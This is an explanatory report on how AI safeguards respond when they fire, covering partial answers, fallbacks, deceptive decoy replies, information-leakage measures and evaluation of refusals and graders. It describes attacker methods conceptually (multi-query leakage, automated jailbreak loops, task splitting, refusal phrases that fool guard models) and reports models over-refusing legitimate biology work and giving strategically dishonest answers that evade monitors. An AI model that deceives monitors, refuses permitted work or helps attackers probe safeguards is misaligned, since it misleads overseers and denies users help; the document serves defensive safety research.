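**Suspected misuse.** A user asks which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas, and the model gives a partial answer:

> It's dangerous to mix bleach with ammonia or with acidic cleaners, including vinegar and some toilet cleaners, because both mixtures give off toxic gas. I've left out quantities and anything else that would help someone produce the gas deliberately. If you've already mixed something, it's important to get into fresh air and call a poison control centre. I can also help you plan how to store your cleaning products.

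The model puts the useful information first, so a frightened person doesn't have to read a disclaimer to reach it. It also says what kind of detail it left out, without suggesting that the user wanted it for a bad purpose.

**Factual doubt.** A user asks whether two branded drain cleaners are safe to use together, and has copied out the label of only one:

> I don't know what's in the second product, so I can't tell you whether they're safe together. The label you copied shows the first one contains bleach. It's safest not to combine them or use one straight after the other until you've checked. The second product's label or safety data sheet should list its ingredients, and if you send me the list, I'll help you read it.

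The response identifies the specific fact the model lacks and still gives the information it has. "I can't help with that" would sound like an accusation, and a general warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't show the user which fact to check.

**Distress.** The chemicals question comes from someone in the United States who has just written that they can't go on:

> I'm so sorry you're in this much pain. I'm not going to talk about chemicals right now, but I want to keep talking with you. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, call 911. You can also call or text 988 at any time to reach a trained counsellor. If that feels too hard, we can talk about what makes it hard or write a message to someone you trust.

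In its guidance on suicidal users, OpenAI rejects replies that change the subject, urge the person to be positive, or open with "I am not a therapist". With the wording above, the model declines one topic but continues the conversation. It asks directly about suicide and also asks what might stop the person from calling, which chatbots rarely do. The reply is also short enough to read in a crisis.

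**An agent's unauthorised action.** A user has told a coding agent to clean up old branches, and the permission check has blocked it from deleting those on a shared server:

> I deleted six old branches from your computer. I didn't delete the four on the shared server, listed below, because a permission check blocked it and your colleagues may still need them. Which of these, if any, do you want me to remove for everyone?

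The request for confirmation states the consequence, "for everyone", so that a user who answers quickly is more likely to understand what they are approving. The model should take the numbers from the system's record of the agent's actions, rather than from its own memory of what it meant to do.

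## What each response reveals to an attacker

Honest users can learn from a notice why another model answered, but attackers learn from the same notice that a safeguard fired. A response can leak forbidden content, such as a missing step in a dangerous procedure. It can also reveal that the safeguard fired, why it fired, and where the boundary lies between the requests it stops and those it allows.

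A response can leak a lot of forbidden content while revealing almost nothing about the safeguard, or the reverse. A bare refusal contains no forbidden content but confirms that the request crossed the safeguard's boundary. If the system instead answers in full and only records the alarm, the attacker gets all the content but learns nothing about the safeguard. Over many requests, learning about the safeguard also helps an attacker get content, because once they have located the boundary, they can ask for whatever lies just inside it.

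### Measuring leaked content

Most safety tests check whether a model gives a forbidden answer, so they can miss an attacker who combines several harmless-looking answers into a harmful one. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much surer the attacker becomes of the right answer to a dangerous question. If the attacker's belief in that answer is p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, the impermissible information leakage is

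p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀)

Suppose the question has four possible answers and the attacker has no idea which is right, so p₀ is 0.25. If the model's replies raise the attacker's probability for the right answer to 0.70, the leakage is 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.25), or about 0.72 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

Multiplying the logarithm by the attacker's final belief makes a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 count 100 times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. The logarithm alone would score both rises equally because both are ninefold, even though an attacker at 0.9 is nearly certain and one at 0.009 still knows almost nothing.

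Now suppose the attacker's belief rises from 0.25 to 0.70 over three answers, passing through 0.35 and 0.48. Scored separately, the answers leak 0.12, 0.15 and 0.26 nats, for a total of only 0.53. This total is too low because the formula weights each early answer by the attacker's belief just after it, rather than by the final belief of 0.70. A developer who allowed up to 0.3 nats per answer would let all three through.

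Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety classifier had flagged. The questions were multiple-choice and served as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A small model tried to learn the answers from a larger model whose input and output were filtered. In biology, asking indirectly leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak. Indirect attempts usually took six exchanges, but they triggered the filters 0.34 times per attempt, compared with 1.15 times for the jailbreak. In chemistry, the difference in leakage could have been due to chance.

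The models are old now, and answering a multiple-choice question correctly is very different from building a weapon. But the low number of alarms is still a problem for any company that looks for attackers by counting alarms.

### What a limit on leakage costs honest users

A safeguard could in principle keep the expected leakage from an answer below a limit, ε, whatever the attacker asks. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple one that returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. If the most revealing answer would leak L, t is ε/L, or 1 if L is below the limit. With L at 0.72 and ε at 0.18, t is 0.25, so honest users lose three-quarters of the benefit of the model's answers.

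The cost grows if the limit has to cover several answers. In total, k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. If that term is zero, keeping ten answers within 0.18 means limiting each to 0.018, and t falls to 2.5%. (These limits apply to averages over everything the model might reply. The three answers above added up to too little because each one happened to move the attacker closer.)

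Nobody would sell a chatbot that returns blank replies at random, but a second theorem covers every safeguard that keeps to the limit. It says that an honest user can learn no more from an answer than

ε + U + P

Here U is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the dangerous question would still be about the answer to the user's question. P is how much the reply reveals about harmless answers to the dangerous question. The ceiling is the lowest value of this sum across all dangerous questions and anything an attacker might already believe.

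When someone asks about bread, U is large because knowing how to make a pathogen more transmissible doesn't help with baking, so the ceiling is too high to matter. A vaccine researcher may need almost the same fact as the attacker, which makes U close to zero. The researcher can then learn little more than ε, unless the reply can give information about something harmless.

The theorem assumes that the developer can specify the dangerous questions, their harmful answers and the attackers' possible beliefs, which nobody can do completely for biology. It also applies one safeguard to everyone, so verified access can ease the trade-off by giving the system some information about who is asking. The calculation of the exact loss from blank replies also assumes that a withheld answer is worth nothing to an honest user and that an attacker learns nothing from a blank reply. The first assumption fails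 when a refusal points to a better source, and the second rarely holds because almost any refusal reveals something about the safeguard.

The result means that careful wording of a partial answer helps only when honest users and attackers need different facts. With the household chemicals, most people need to know which products to keep apart and a poisoner needs quantities, so honest users lose little if the answer leaves the quantities out. When honest users and attackers need the same fact, a partial answer can't give it to only one of them. A model that judges each partial answer separately can also exceed the limit over a conversation without breaking its policy.

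### Leakage over a conversation or an account

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimate how many attempts an attacker needs from the information in each reply. Their target can be a hidden text or simply whether an attack will succeed. If each reply leaks I bits about the target and the attacker accepts a failure rate of δ, the number of queries is roughly

log₂(1/δ) / I

For a failure rate of 1%, an attacker needs about 6.6 bits of information. At 0.01 bits per reply, that takes about 660 queries, and doubling the leakage per reply halves the number of queries. In tests on seven models, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about a hundred when the system also showed the probability of each token, and a few dozen when it showed the model's full reasoning.

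The formula is not a strict minimum, although Kaneko and Baldwin present it as one. A reply that settled a yes-or-no question would carry one bit and end the search after one query, while the formula gives a minimum of nearly seven. The measured relationship is better evidence. For attacks that adapted to each reply, the number of queries fell almost exactly in proportion as leakage rose. This did not hold for attacks that ignored the replies, so making replies less informative mainly slows down attackers who learn from them.

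Information can also leak early. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), AI agents held business secrets while they exchanged messages. The average share disclosed rose from 2.0% after one turn to 32.1% after twenty, but about 60% of first disclosures came between the first and third turns. A safeguard that starts looking for patterns after ten turns would miss most first disclosures. Hazardous knowledge may leak at a different pace than business secrets.

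Filtering the replies doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context, its other, harmless outputs still carry some information about the secret.

A system can track how risk changes over a conversation instead of judging each message alone. Jin (2026) found in *HoneyRoute* that risk scores climbed from turn to turn in simulated attacks and stayed flat in harmless conversations. On new test conversations, a rule that combined this trend with each message's score caught all 35 attacks and wrongly flagged 2 of 25 harmless conversations. Language models wrote these conversations, so real attackers may be harder to distinguish from harmless users.

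An attacker can get around limits on one account by opening another. Jin tried to match disguised requests to the attack campaign they came from, using the requests' content, style and risk scores. The best match was right 57% of the time with 30 campaigns, but only 25% with 150. This accuracy is far better than chance and could give an investigator a lead, but is much too low to justify banning someone automatically.

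### Comparing the responses

| Response | Forbidden content it leaks | What it reveals about the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | None | The system declined, so the request was probably over the boundary |
| Refusal with a reason | None, if the reason is general | The subject that caused the refusal, or the exact trigger if the reason is too specific |
| Safe completion | General information, which can add up over several answers | Roughly where the boundary lies, from what the answer leaves out |
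| Visible fallback | Whatever the weaker model can and will provide | A classifier fired, and often for which subject |
| Hidden degradation | Whatever survives in the weakened answer | Little at first, but comparing answers can expose it |
| Delayed account action | The whole answer | Nothing at the time; later, that something in the account's history caused the action |
| Deliberately false answer | Little, if the false parts are useless and the true parts are harmless | Nothing until the attacker discovers the deception |

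No response in the table is best in both columns. Hidden degradation and false answers reveal the least about the safeguard, but they do so by misleading the user. Anthropic dropped the hidden version of Fable 5's safeguard after a day of criticism.

Giving a reason for a refusal can reveal less to an attacker than it seems to. A refusal without a reason reveals at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits if the attacker was already 99% sure of being refused. Naming one of five equally likely subjects would add about 2.3 bits, but someone who has just asked for malware already expects the label "cyber", so they learn little from it. The label is still useful to a user whose harmless code triggered the classifier. Pointing to the word that triggered it in a 1,000-word prompt could reveal about 10 bits, and the attacker would know what to change.

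### The case for false answers

A deliberately false answer looks like the help an attacker wanted but doesn't work. Its advocates propose it as a defence against automated attacks, in which one program keeps rewriting a prompt and another model checks whether the reply is a success. The checking model can easily recognise a refusal, so every refusal gives the attacker reliable feedback.

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, state this argument mathematically. If a safeguard only blocks, the attacker's chance of success can approach certainty as the number of attempts grows. If it instead returns failures that look like successes, the attacker can't easily pick out the real successes.

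Suppose a model would produce 100 harmful answers during an attack, and its safeguard catches 95 of them. The attacker's checking model discards the refusals and selects the 5 harmful answers that got through, plus 5 harmless ones by mistake. If the attacker then tests ten candidates by hand, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

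If the safeguard instead replaces the 95 refusals with false answers, and the checking model accepts 80% of them, the checking model now selects 86 answers, of which 5 are real. The chance of finding a real one in ten tests falls to about 45%.

Experiments support the idea. In tests with three automated attack programs, Soosahabi and Namsani nearly eliminated confirmed successes. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, replaced refusals with harmless replies that looked like successful jailbreaks. In the best case, this cut the attack success rate from 94% to zero. Average reductions for the six models ranged from 11 to 61 percentage points. On one benchmark, however, the strongest attack still succeeded against one small model 78% of the time, down from 97%. False answers may also waste an attacker's time and money, as Li (2026) reports in *HoneyTrap*.

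The argument depends on real successes being hard to check, and Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where the attacker can verify every attempt directly and easily. That is a serious limitation in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often run the code and see whether it works.

Attackers can also learn to expect deception. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers), concludes that current decoys run by language models won't fool an intelligent human. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that identified decoys 97% of the time when told what to look for, and 19% otherwise. Those were decoy computers rather than false answers in a chat, but both probably work less well once attackers expect them.

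Once an attacker knows about the deception, even a false answer leaks some information. If a question has four equally likely answers and the attacker knows that the model's answer is false, the probability of each of the other three rises from 0.25 to 0.33. By the earlier formula, that leaks about 0.10 nats.

### Honesty and harm to misflagged users

The strongest practical objection to giving false answers is that most people who trigger a safeguard may be innocent. In the earlier example, only 1.9% of alarms were real, so about 98 of every 100 false answers would go to innocent users. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together and gets a convincing false answer could mix them and inhale toxic gas.

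Suppose a false answer does 100 units of harm to an honest user and a refusal does 10, while deceiving an attacker prevents 20 units of harm that a refusal would not. A false answer is then better only when the odds that the alarm is real exceed 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 82%. In the earlier example, the probability after two checks was far lower, at 46%.

The experiments do little to answer this objection. In Zhao and colleagues' system, any safety refusal triggers a false answer, even when the model was wrong to refuse. They report no loss of usefulness, but they measured it with an instruction-following test, which is weak evidence of how the system treats people whose harmless questions sound dangerous. Some of the false answers were meaningless text in Morse code or emoji, which would at least puzzle an honest user rather than mislead them.

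Jin's system sends suspicious requests to a decoy model. In a test with 30 legitimate questions about defensive security, it diverted nine at first and one after extra training. The decoy often gave the same answer as the real model, so a diverted user might not be harmed. But another version, which planted fake credentials in suspicious conversations, would have planted them in response to 38.7% of 300 harmless requests. Jin nevertheless claims in the paper's ethics statement that harmless users see no change in behaviour.

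The objection that lying is dishonest holds at any error rate. Claude's constitution argues that as AIs gain influence, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about the world and about themselves (reproduced in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). If a company admits that its model lies to suspicious users, everyone who gets a surprising answer has to wonder whether they looked suspicious and were lied to.

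False answers also make a model harder to test. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models already respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong. These answers fooled every output monitor the researchers tried. A company could therefore record a serious breach when the model had revealed nothing dangerous. Probes of the models' internal activity detected the deception reliably, but outside testers usually can't use them.

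Decoys are easier to justify in ordinary computer security because an honest person has little reason to log in to a fake server. But many of the people whose requests get flagged on a public chatbot are honest. Unless a company has strong evidence against a particular account, it should refuse rather than lie.

The same idea can be used less deceptively, to change how a model fails under attack. *Training with Honeypots* describes safety training with answers that look harmful to automated judges but have little practical use. On average, this training reduced the number of successful attacks and made the remaining harmful-looking answers less useful, while preserving performance on normal tasks.

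### Making attempts less informative and more expensive

The simplest way for a company to slow attackers down without lying to anyone is to keep scores, thresholds and matched phrases out of its responses. Anthropic's API does this by naming only a broad category. Developers should also hide token probabilities and raw reasoning where users don't need them, because exposing them made attacks much faster in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests.

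When it is enough to answer and record a request, delaying any penalty also hides which request led to the penalty. If a company suspends an account after 200 requests, the attacker can't tell whether one request or several together caused the suspension. Suspending accounts in batches would also hide when the company decided to suspend each one. An honest user who appeals still needs to know the general reason for the suspension.

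Limits on repeated alarms slow the search. An attacker who needs 1,000 refused attempts would take 50 days with a limit of 20 a day, or one day with 50 accounts. Anthropic counts every refused request against the customer's ordinary rate limits, even when it doesn't charge for the refusal. The account thresholds described earlier can be stricter because they count only suspicious requests.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals, and says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge depends on the category and on whether the model had started to answer.

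| Refusal | Charge |
|---|---|
| Before any output: biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction | The normal rate for the request |
| Before any output: cybersecurity, general harms or no named category | None |
| After the answer has started, in any category | The input and the output already sent |

Anthropic charges for refusals in categories where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026, and it may change the list as its classifiers change. Leaving out cybersecurity makes sense, since routine security work triggers many false alarms. If a charged refusal leads to a fallback, the customer pays for both attempts, although a credit covers the cost of caching the conversation again for the second model.

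Charging for refusals probably does little to deter attackers who use short prompts. Anthropic's sample refusal has 412 input tokens and no output. At an illustrative price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 such refusals would cost about $4. The cost becomes more noticeable with long prompts or millions of attempts, which are also the cases where free refusals would help an attacker most.

Charging for a refusal harms a misflagged user much less than giving a false answer, but it still makes some people pay for the classifier's mistakes. A low volume of false positives doesn't show that most charged refusals are correct, because real attacks may be rarer still. A biologist with a long document could pay repeatedly for no answer, so it would be fair to refund refusals that a later review finds mistaken. If an attacker uses a stolen key, the key's owner gets the bill, though an unexpected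 charge may alert them to the theft.

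## Testing the responses before and after release

Many safety tests only classify each response as safe or unsafe. This may be enough for a bare refusal, but it doesn't show whether a partial answer was useful, whether a helpline in the response still exists or whether the fallback model completed the task. A developer can start by testing single prompts, where the cause of an error is easiest to find, and work up to the complete system.

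### Matched prompts and harmless look-alikes

The first tests should use pairs of prompts that differ only in wording (wording pairs) or only in the user's stated purpose (intent pairs). The two fireworks prompts described earlier are close to a wording pair, so the system should give the same details for both. In an intent pair, one user might be writing a safety leaflet while the other wants to hurt a neighbour, and the response should change. The developer can report how often wording alone changes what the user gets, and how often a stated harmful purpose fails to change it. Both rates are needed because a system that refused everything would pass every wording test while failing every intent test.

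The next set should contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic tests harmful and harmless prompts on the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5 responded safely to 96.94% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.01% of the harmless ones. On Claude.ai, where a system prompt applies, it responded safely to 98.51% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.49% of the harmless ones. Testing both sets showed that unsafe responses fell by about half while mistaken refusals rose.

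When a safeguard flags a harmless prompt but another model answers it, a test that counts refusals may miss the false alarm, so developers should report alarms separately. They also need many prompts to measure a low false-positive rate. If a system raises no alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts, developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. With only 300 prompts, the limit would be 1%.

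The average can also hide differences between subjects. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes 10,552 runs of biology tasks. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on pathogens. It also refused work that was less obviously risky, such as assessing how genetic variants affect a patient's response to drugs. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish.

### Long conversations and interrupted answers

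Results on single prompts don't reliably predict how a model will behave in long conversations. For Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts write a persona, goals and tactics for a simulated user, which a Claude model then plays. In tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded safely to 99.34% of single messages that suggested a risk, but behaved appropriately throughout only 58% of the longer conversations. On Claude.ai, the figure for longer conversations was 96%. The 58% figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the test is too small to detect a modest change between versions.

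Experts should also read some of the transcripts. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, suggested substitutes for self-harm such as drawing on the skin in red marker, which is clinically contested advice. The model also introduced diagnostic labels that users hadn't mentioned. A checklist that covered only sympathy and a helpline would have missed both problems.

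Alarms that fire midway through an answer need their own tests. In LatchBio's tests outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. Testers should trigger alarms before the first word, partway through the text and after an agent has changed something, then check what is left behind, such as half a list of safety instructions or a partly updated database.

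How much help an attacker gets also depends on when the safeguard triggers. Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Besides the detection rate, a developer needs to know how much of the attack the model had completed by the time it was flagged.

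### The full system under attack

The final tests before release should include every classifier, router, system prompt and fallback, running in the software that customers use. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi but 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity, so a test in one program may not predict what happens in another.

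Anthropic tested the full system in about 440 investigations per model. A version of Opus 4.8 trained to help without the usual refusals tried to get each model to assist with misuse while the production classifiers and fallback were running. Fable 5 fell back to Opus in over half of the conversations and was less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8.

A failed attack is good evidence that a safeguard works only if the model could have done the task without the safeguard. Anthropic therefore chose cyber tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. Its automated attacker could rewind the conversation after a block and split the task into smaller pieces. The attacker completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8.

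Test conditions can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. A public contest against similar safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts without producing a universal jailbreak, but participants couldn't rewind a conversation or use the API. Within hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on single cyber questions.

### Measures for each response

| Response | What to measure | An error that a safe/unsafe score can miss |
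|---|---|---|
| Refusal | False-positive rate, by subject and profession | Nearly every virologist gets a refusal |
| Safe completion or other partial answer | Severity of the most harmful detail, usefulness, and truthfulness about what is missing | The answer conceals that it is incomplete |
| Redirection | Share of referrals that are current, local and suited to the problem | The helpline has closed |
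| Fallback | Share of tasks affected, quality and safety of the other model's answers, and share of switches with a notice | The weaker model breaks the user's code |
| Escalation | Typical and slowest times to a human decision, and agreement between reviewers | An urgent case waits for days |
| Abstention | Share of wrong answers given and right answers withheld | The model says it doesn't know something it does know |
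| Answering and recording | Severity of what the user received, and share of real misuse that later review finds | A fraudulent account stays open for months |

Testers should rate the severity of the whole conversation, because several mild answers can be dangerous when combined. The leakage measure described earlier accounts for this. Testers should also report the worst cases along with the average.

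Somebody also has to check that referrals are still correct. Anthropic warns that the API version of its model may still direct people with eating disorders to a discontinued helpline, whereas Claude.ai's system prompt gives the model a current one. An automated grader that only checks whether the answer mentions a helpline would accept both the discontinued helpline and the current one.

The median time to decide an escalated case can hide long delays. If 95 cases take ten minutes and five take three days, the median is still ten minutes. The company should report the slowest cases separately, especially those marked urgent.

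Testers can measure truthfulness by comparing the notices users received with the system's log of interventions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original description of Fable 5's hidden safeguard, under which Claude would "still respond helpfully". That safeguard would have scored zero because it gave no notices. For partial answers, a grader can check whether the user could tell what kind of detail the model left out.

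### The bias in scoring only safe answers

A helpfulness score that leaves out unsafe answers can favour the less safe model. Suppose that model A gives safe answers to 60 of 100 prompts, and those answers have a mean helpfulness of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. Model B gives safe answers to 90 of the prompts, with a mean of 3.3. A scores higher if only safe answers count. If unsafe answers count as zero, B scores higher, with 90 × 3.3 / 100 = 2.97 compared with 60 × 3.5 / 100 = 2.10 for A.

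B could also be more helpful than A on the prompts they both handle safely. Suppose B averages 3.6 on the 60 prompts where both are safe and 2.7 on 30 harder ones where only B is. B's overall mean is still 3.3, because it includes the hard prompts that A's mean leaves out.

Counting unsafe answers as zero is also a value judgement. On this scale a bare refusal scores 1, so an unsafe answer is only one point worse. If each unsafe answer scored −10 instead, A's average would be −1.90 and B's 1.97. Developers should therefore publish the share of safe answers, the severity of the unsafe ones and the helpfulness of the safe ones, as well as any combined score. This bias probably doesn't explain the gains from safe-completion training, since those models were mostly at least as safe as the models they were compared with.

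Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, had the same problem when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished but Fable 5 refused, and it acknowledges that the comparison covers only tasks Fable 5 did not refuse. If those refusals counted as zero, Fable 5's average would fall to about 90.3. That would be lower than Opus 4.8's average if Opus 4.8 did about as well on those 26 tasks as on the rest.

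### When graders mistake a refusal phrase for safety

Developers usually rely on automated graders because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Some graders are guard models, which classify prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted refusal phrases into harmful answers without changing anything else.

One guard model, WildGuard-7B, flagged about 67% of the 282 harmful answers in a standard test set. Adding "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of each answer changed the model's label from harmful to harmless on 37.72% of them, so it flagged only about 30%. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, together changed the label on only 0.71%.

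The problem was smaller in most other guards. For the seven that the researchers tried to repair, inserting at least one of three refusal phrases changed the verdict on an average of 16.39% of harmful answers. Turning off a small number of internal components in each guard reduced the average to 3.44%, and the guards remained about as accurate on unmodified answers.

The likely cause is the training data. In one dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful", so a guard could learn to treat a refusal phrase as proof of safety. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers, including explanations and redirections, made this mistake about 5% of the time, not much more than with the control sentences.

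A grader that accepts harmful answers because they contain refusal phrases could seriously distort a comparison of responses. A partial answer often declines one thing before helping with another, so the grader may accept it even if the help is dangerous. Developers can check for this fault by adding refusal phrases to answers they know are harmful and seeing whether the grader's verdict changes.

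### Comparing automated graders

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 20 graders on more than 3,500 prompt-answer pairs. Each harmful prompt was paired with four harmful answers and eight harmless ones, which included refusals, redirections, irrelevant text and empty promises to help. A grader got half credit for a prompt if it rated all four harmful answers above every safe one, and up to full credit if it also rated them above the irrelevant and useless answers.

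| Type of grader | Best overall score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with a sample harmful answer | 0.823 |
| General language model with grading instructions | 0.750 |
| Trained safety classifier | 0.613 |
| Search for stock refusal phrases | 0.005 |

Word overlap worked surprisingly well, but that isn't a good reason to stop using language models as graders. The method needs a sample harmful answer for every prompt. It may also have benefited because models without safety training wrote many of the samples and some of the harmful answers in the test.

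Developers can learn from specific grading errors. With one set of instructions, the grader rated answers that refused and then complied as less harmful, on average, than answers that only repeated the prompt. The best-performing instructions avoided this error by telling the grader to ignore disclaimers and warnings. Another set told the grader not to treat empty affirmations as harmful, but it still gave answers like "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide", with nothing after them, an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1.

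Newer rubrics focus on what the answer would help someone do. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use a scale from 1 (no substantive harmful help) to 5 (fully carrying out the harmful request). Adding an apology to a dangerous recipe doesn't lower its score. They grade the reasoning separately from the answer, and don't count a missing answer as a successful refusal. Grading the reasoning matters for products that show it to users. Anthropic found a few cases where Mythos 5's reasoning summaries revealed sensitive content that the final answer had withheld.

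*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) also scores harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counts 3 or more as harmful. It uses this scale to compare training on a fixed refusal with training on explanations that redirect the user. In one test with a small Mistral model, 23.9% of responses were harmful with fixed refusals and 10.5% with explanations. After further training on other data, the rates rose to 86.5% and 70.1%. The rate was still lower with explanations, but both were far too high, so a company that customises a model should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

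### Why partial answers are the hardest case

Bare refusals and full answers are usually easy to grade. Partial answers are harder because the grader has to decide whether a particular detail matters, which may require expertise in the subject. The grader also has to score how useful the answer is, and even experts may disagree on both judgments.

Graders and models can also confuse cautious wording with cautious content. Anthropic describes a test in which a user asked for the warning signs of grooming, a question a worried parent might ask. Mythos 5 recognised that the information could be misused and added warnings, but it withheld none of the substance and gave more operational detail than an earlier model had, including examples of language groomers use. A grader influenced by tone might have scored this as a careful partial answer.

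Experts can write two lists for each prompt, one of facts a useful answer should include and one of details it must leave out. For the household-chemicals question, the first list might contain the products to keep apart and what to do after an accident, while the second would contain quantities and ways to trap the gas. The grader then checks for these items instead of judging the overall impression. Experts still need to read a sample of answers because a model may reveal something dangerous that nobody listed.

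### Scoring Claude Fable 5 with fallback

When one model refuses a question and another answers it, testers have to decide which model the score belongs to. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many questions, especially in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several testers handled this. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported results for the next version, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

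| Test and model | Fallback answers count | Fallbacks count as failures | Fallbacks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the task counts that Vals AI published. On SRE Bench, for example, 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the other 67, or 41.8%.

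The way fallbacks are scored can greatly change a model's ranking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th when fallbacks counted as failures. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a buyer who looked only at the index would have missed the problem with science questions.

Counting fallback answers measures what customers get with fallback turned on, while counting them as failures measures the product without it. Excluding them comes closer to measuring the stronger model's own ability, but the remaining tasks may be easier or otherwise different. Testers who exclude them should therefore compare other models on the same remaining tasks, though sometimes there are too few, as on one of LatchBio's benchmarks, where Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100.

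The fallback rate also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks across its main index, mostly science questions, and on 2% of tasks in its test of real-world work. At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Testers also have to repeat their tests when a safeguard changes. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that Fable 5's score on a software engineering test fell by roughly 10 points, to 54.8%, after Anthropic added the new cyber classifier in summer 2026. It still scored higher than Opus 4.8, which got 45.3%, and its results on office work barely changed. Some organisations can't run every test. ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

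### Recording which model answered

Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing AI models, records the data needed to calculate all three kinds of score. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect records the model the tester requested, the model that answered and the number of requests the fallback model served. It adds these up for each task, so a tester can filter the results for tasks with fallbacks. The transcript labels each answer from another model.

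One alarm can produce many fallback answers because the API keeps sending later messages to the weaker model. If an alarm fires on turn 3 of a 20-turn task, the fallback model might answer 18 times. Testers can distinguish the later answers from new alarms because Inspect records these answers as fallbacks too, but with an empty list of handoffs.

If no fallback model answers, Inspect treats the refusal as ordinary output by default. The task then usually scores zero, which looks the same as a failed attempt. Testers can turn on "fail_on_refusal" to record an error with the model's name and the refusal category. The error normally stops the whole test at the first refusal, so they also need to set Inspect to continue after errors.

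UK AISI warns that the refusal category isn't available when a fallback model answers, although Anthropic's sample record described earlier includes one. Testers who need the category should check their own logs or rerun the prompts without fallback.

### Checks after release

Even a good test set can't predict everything users will do. After release, a company can test its responses to other alarms with the randomised comparison suggested earlier for helpline referrals. It should decide in advance when to stop the comparison. If 30% of users get what they need from the current response, the company would need about 3,800 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 33%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a trial. Of the examples described earlier, the Dutch helpline trial is the closest, but it didn't involve a chatbot.

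Human reviewers should also read random samples of alarms to estimate how many were correct. Missed misuse is harder to find. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier missed only five harmful ones, so a random sample of 1,000 requests without alarms would almost certainly contain none of them. Reviewers can find more by oversampling requests that scored just below the threshold. They should then correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate how much misuse was missed.

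Both companies have published some results from live traffic. OpenAI estimated how much inadequate responses in sensitive conversations had fallen, and Anthropic reported refusal rates for its classifiers and the share of Fable 5 sessions with a fallback. Anthropic's figures don't show how many refusals and fallbacks were mistakes.

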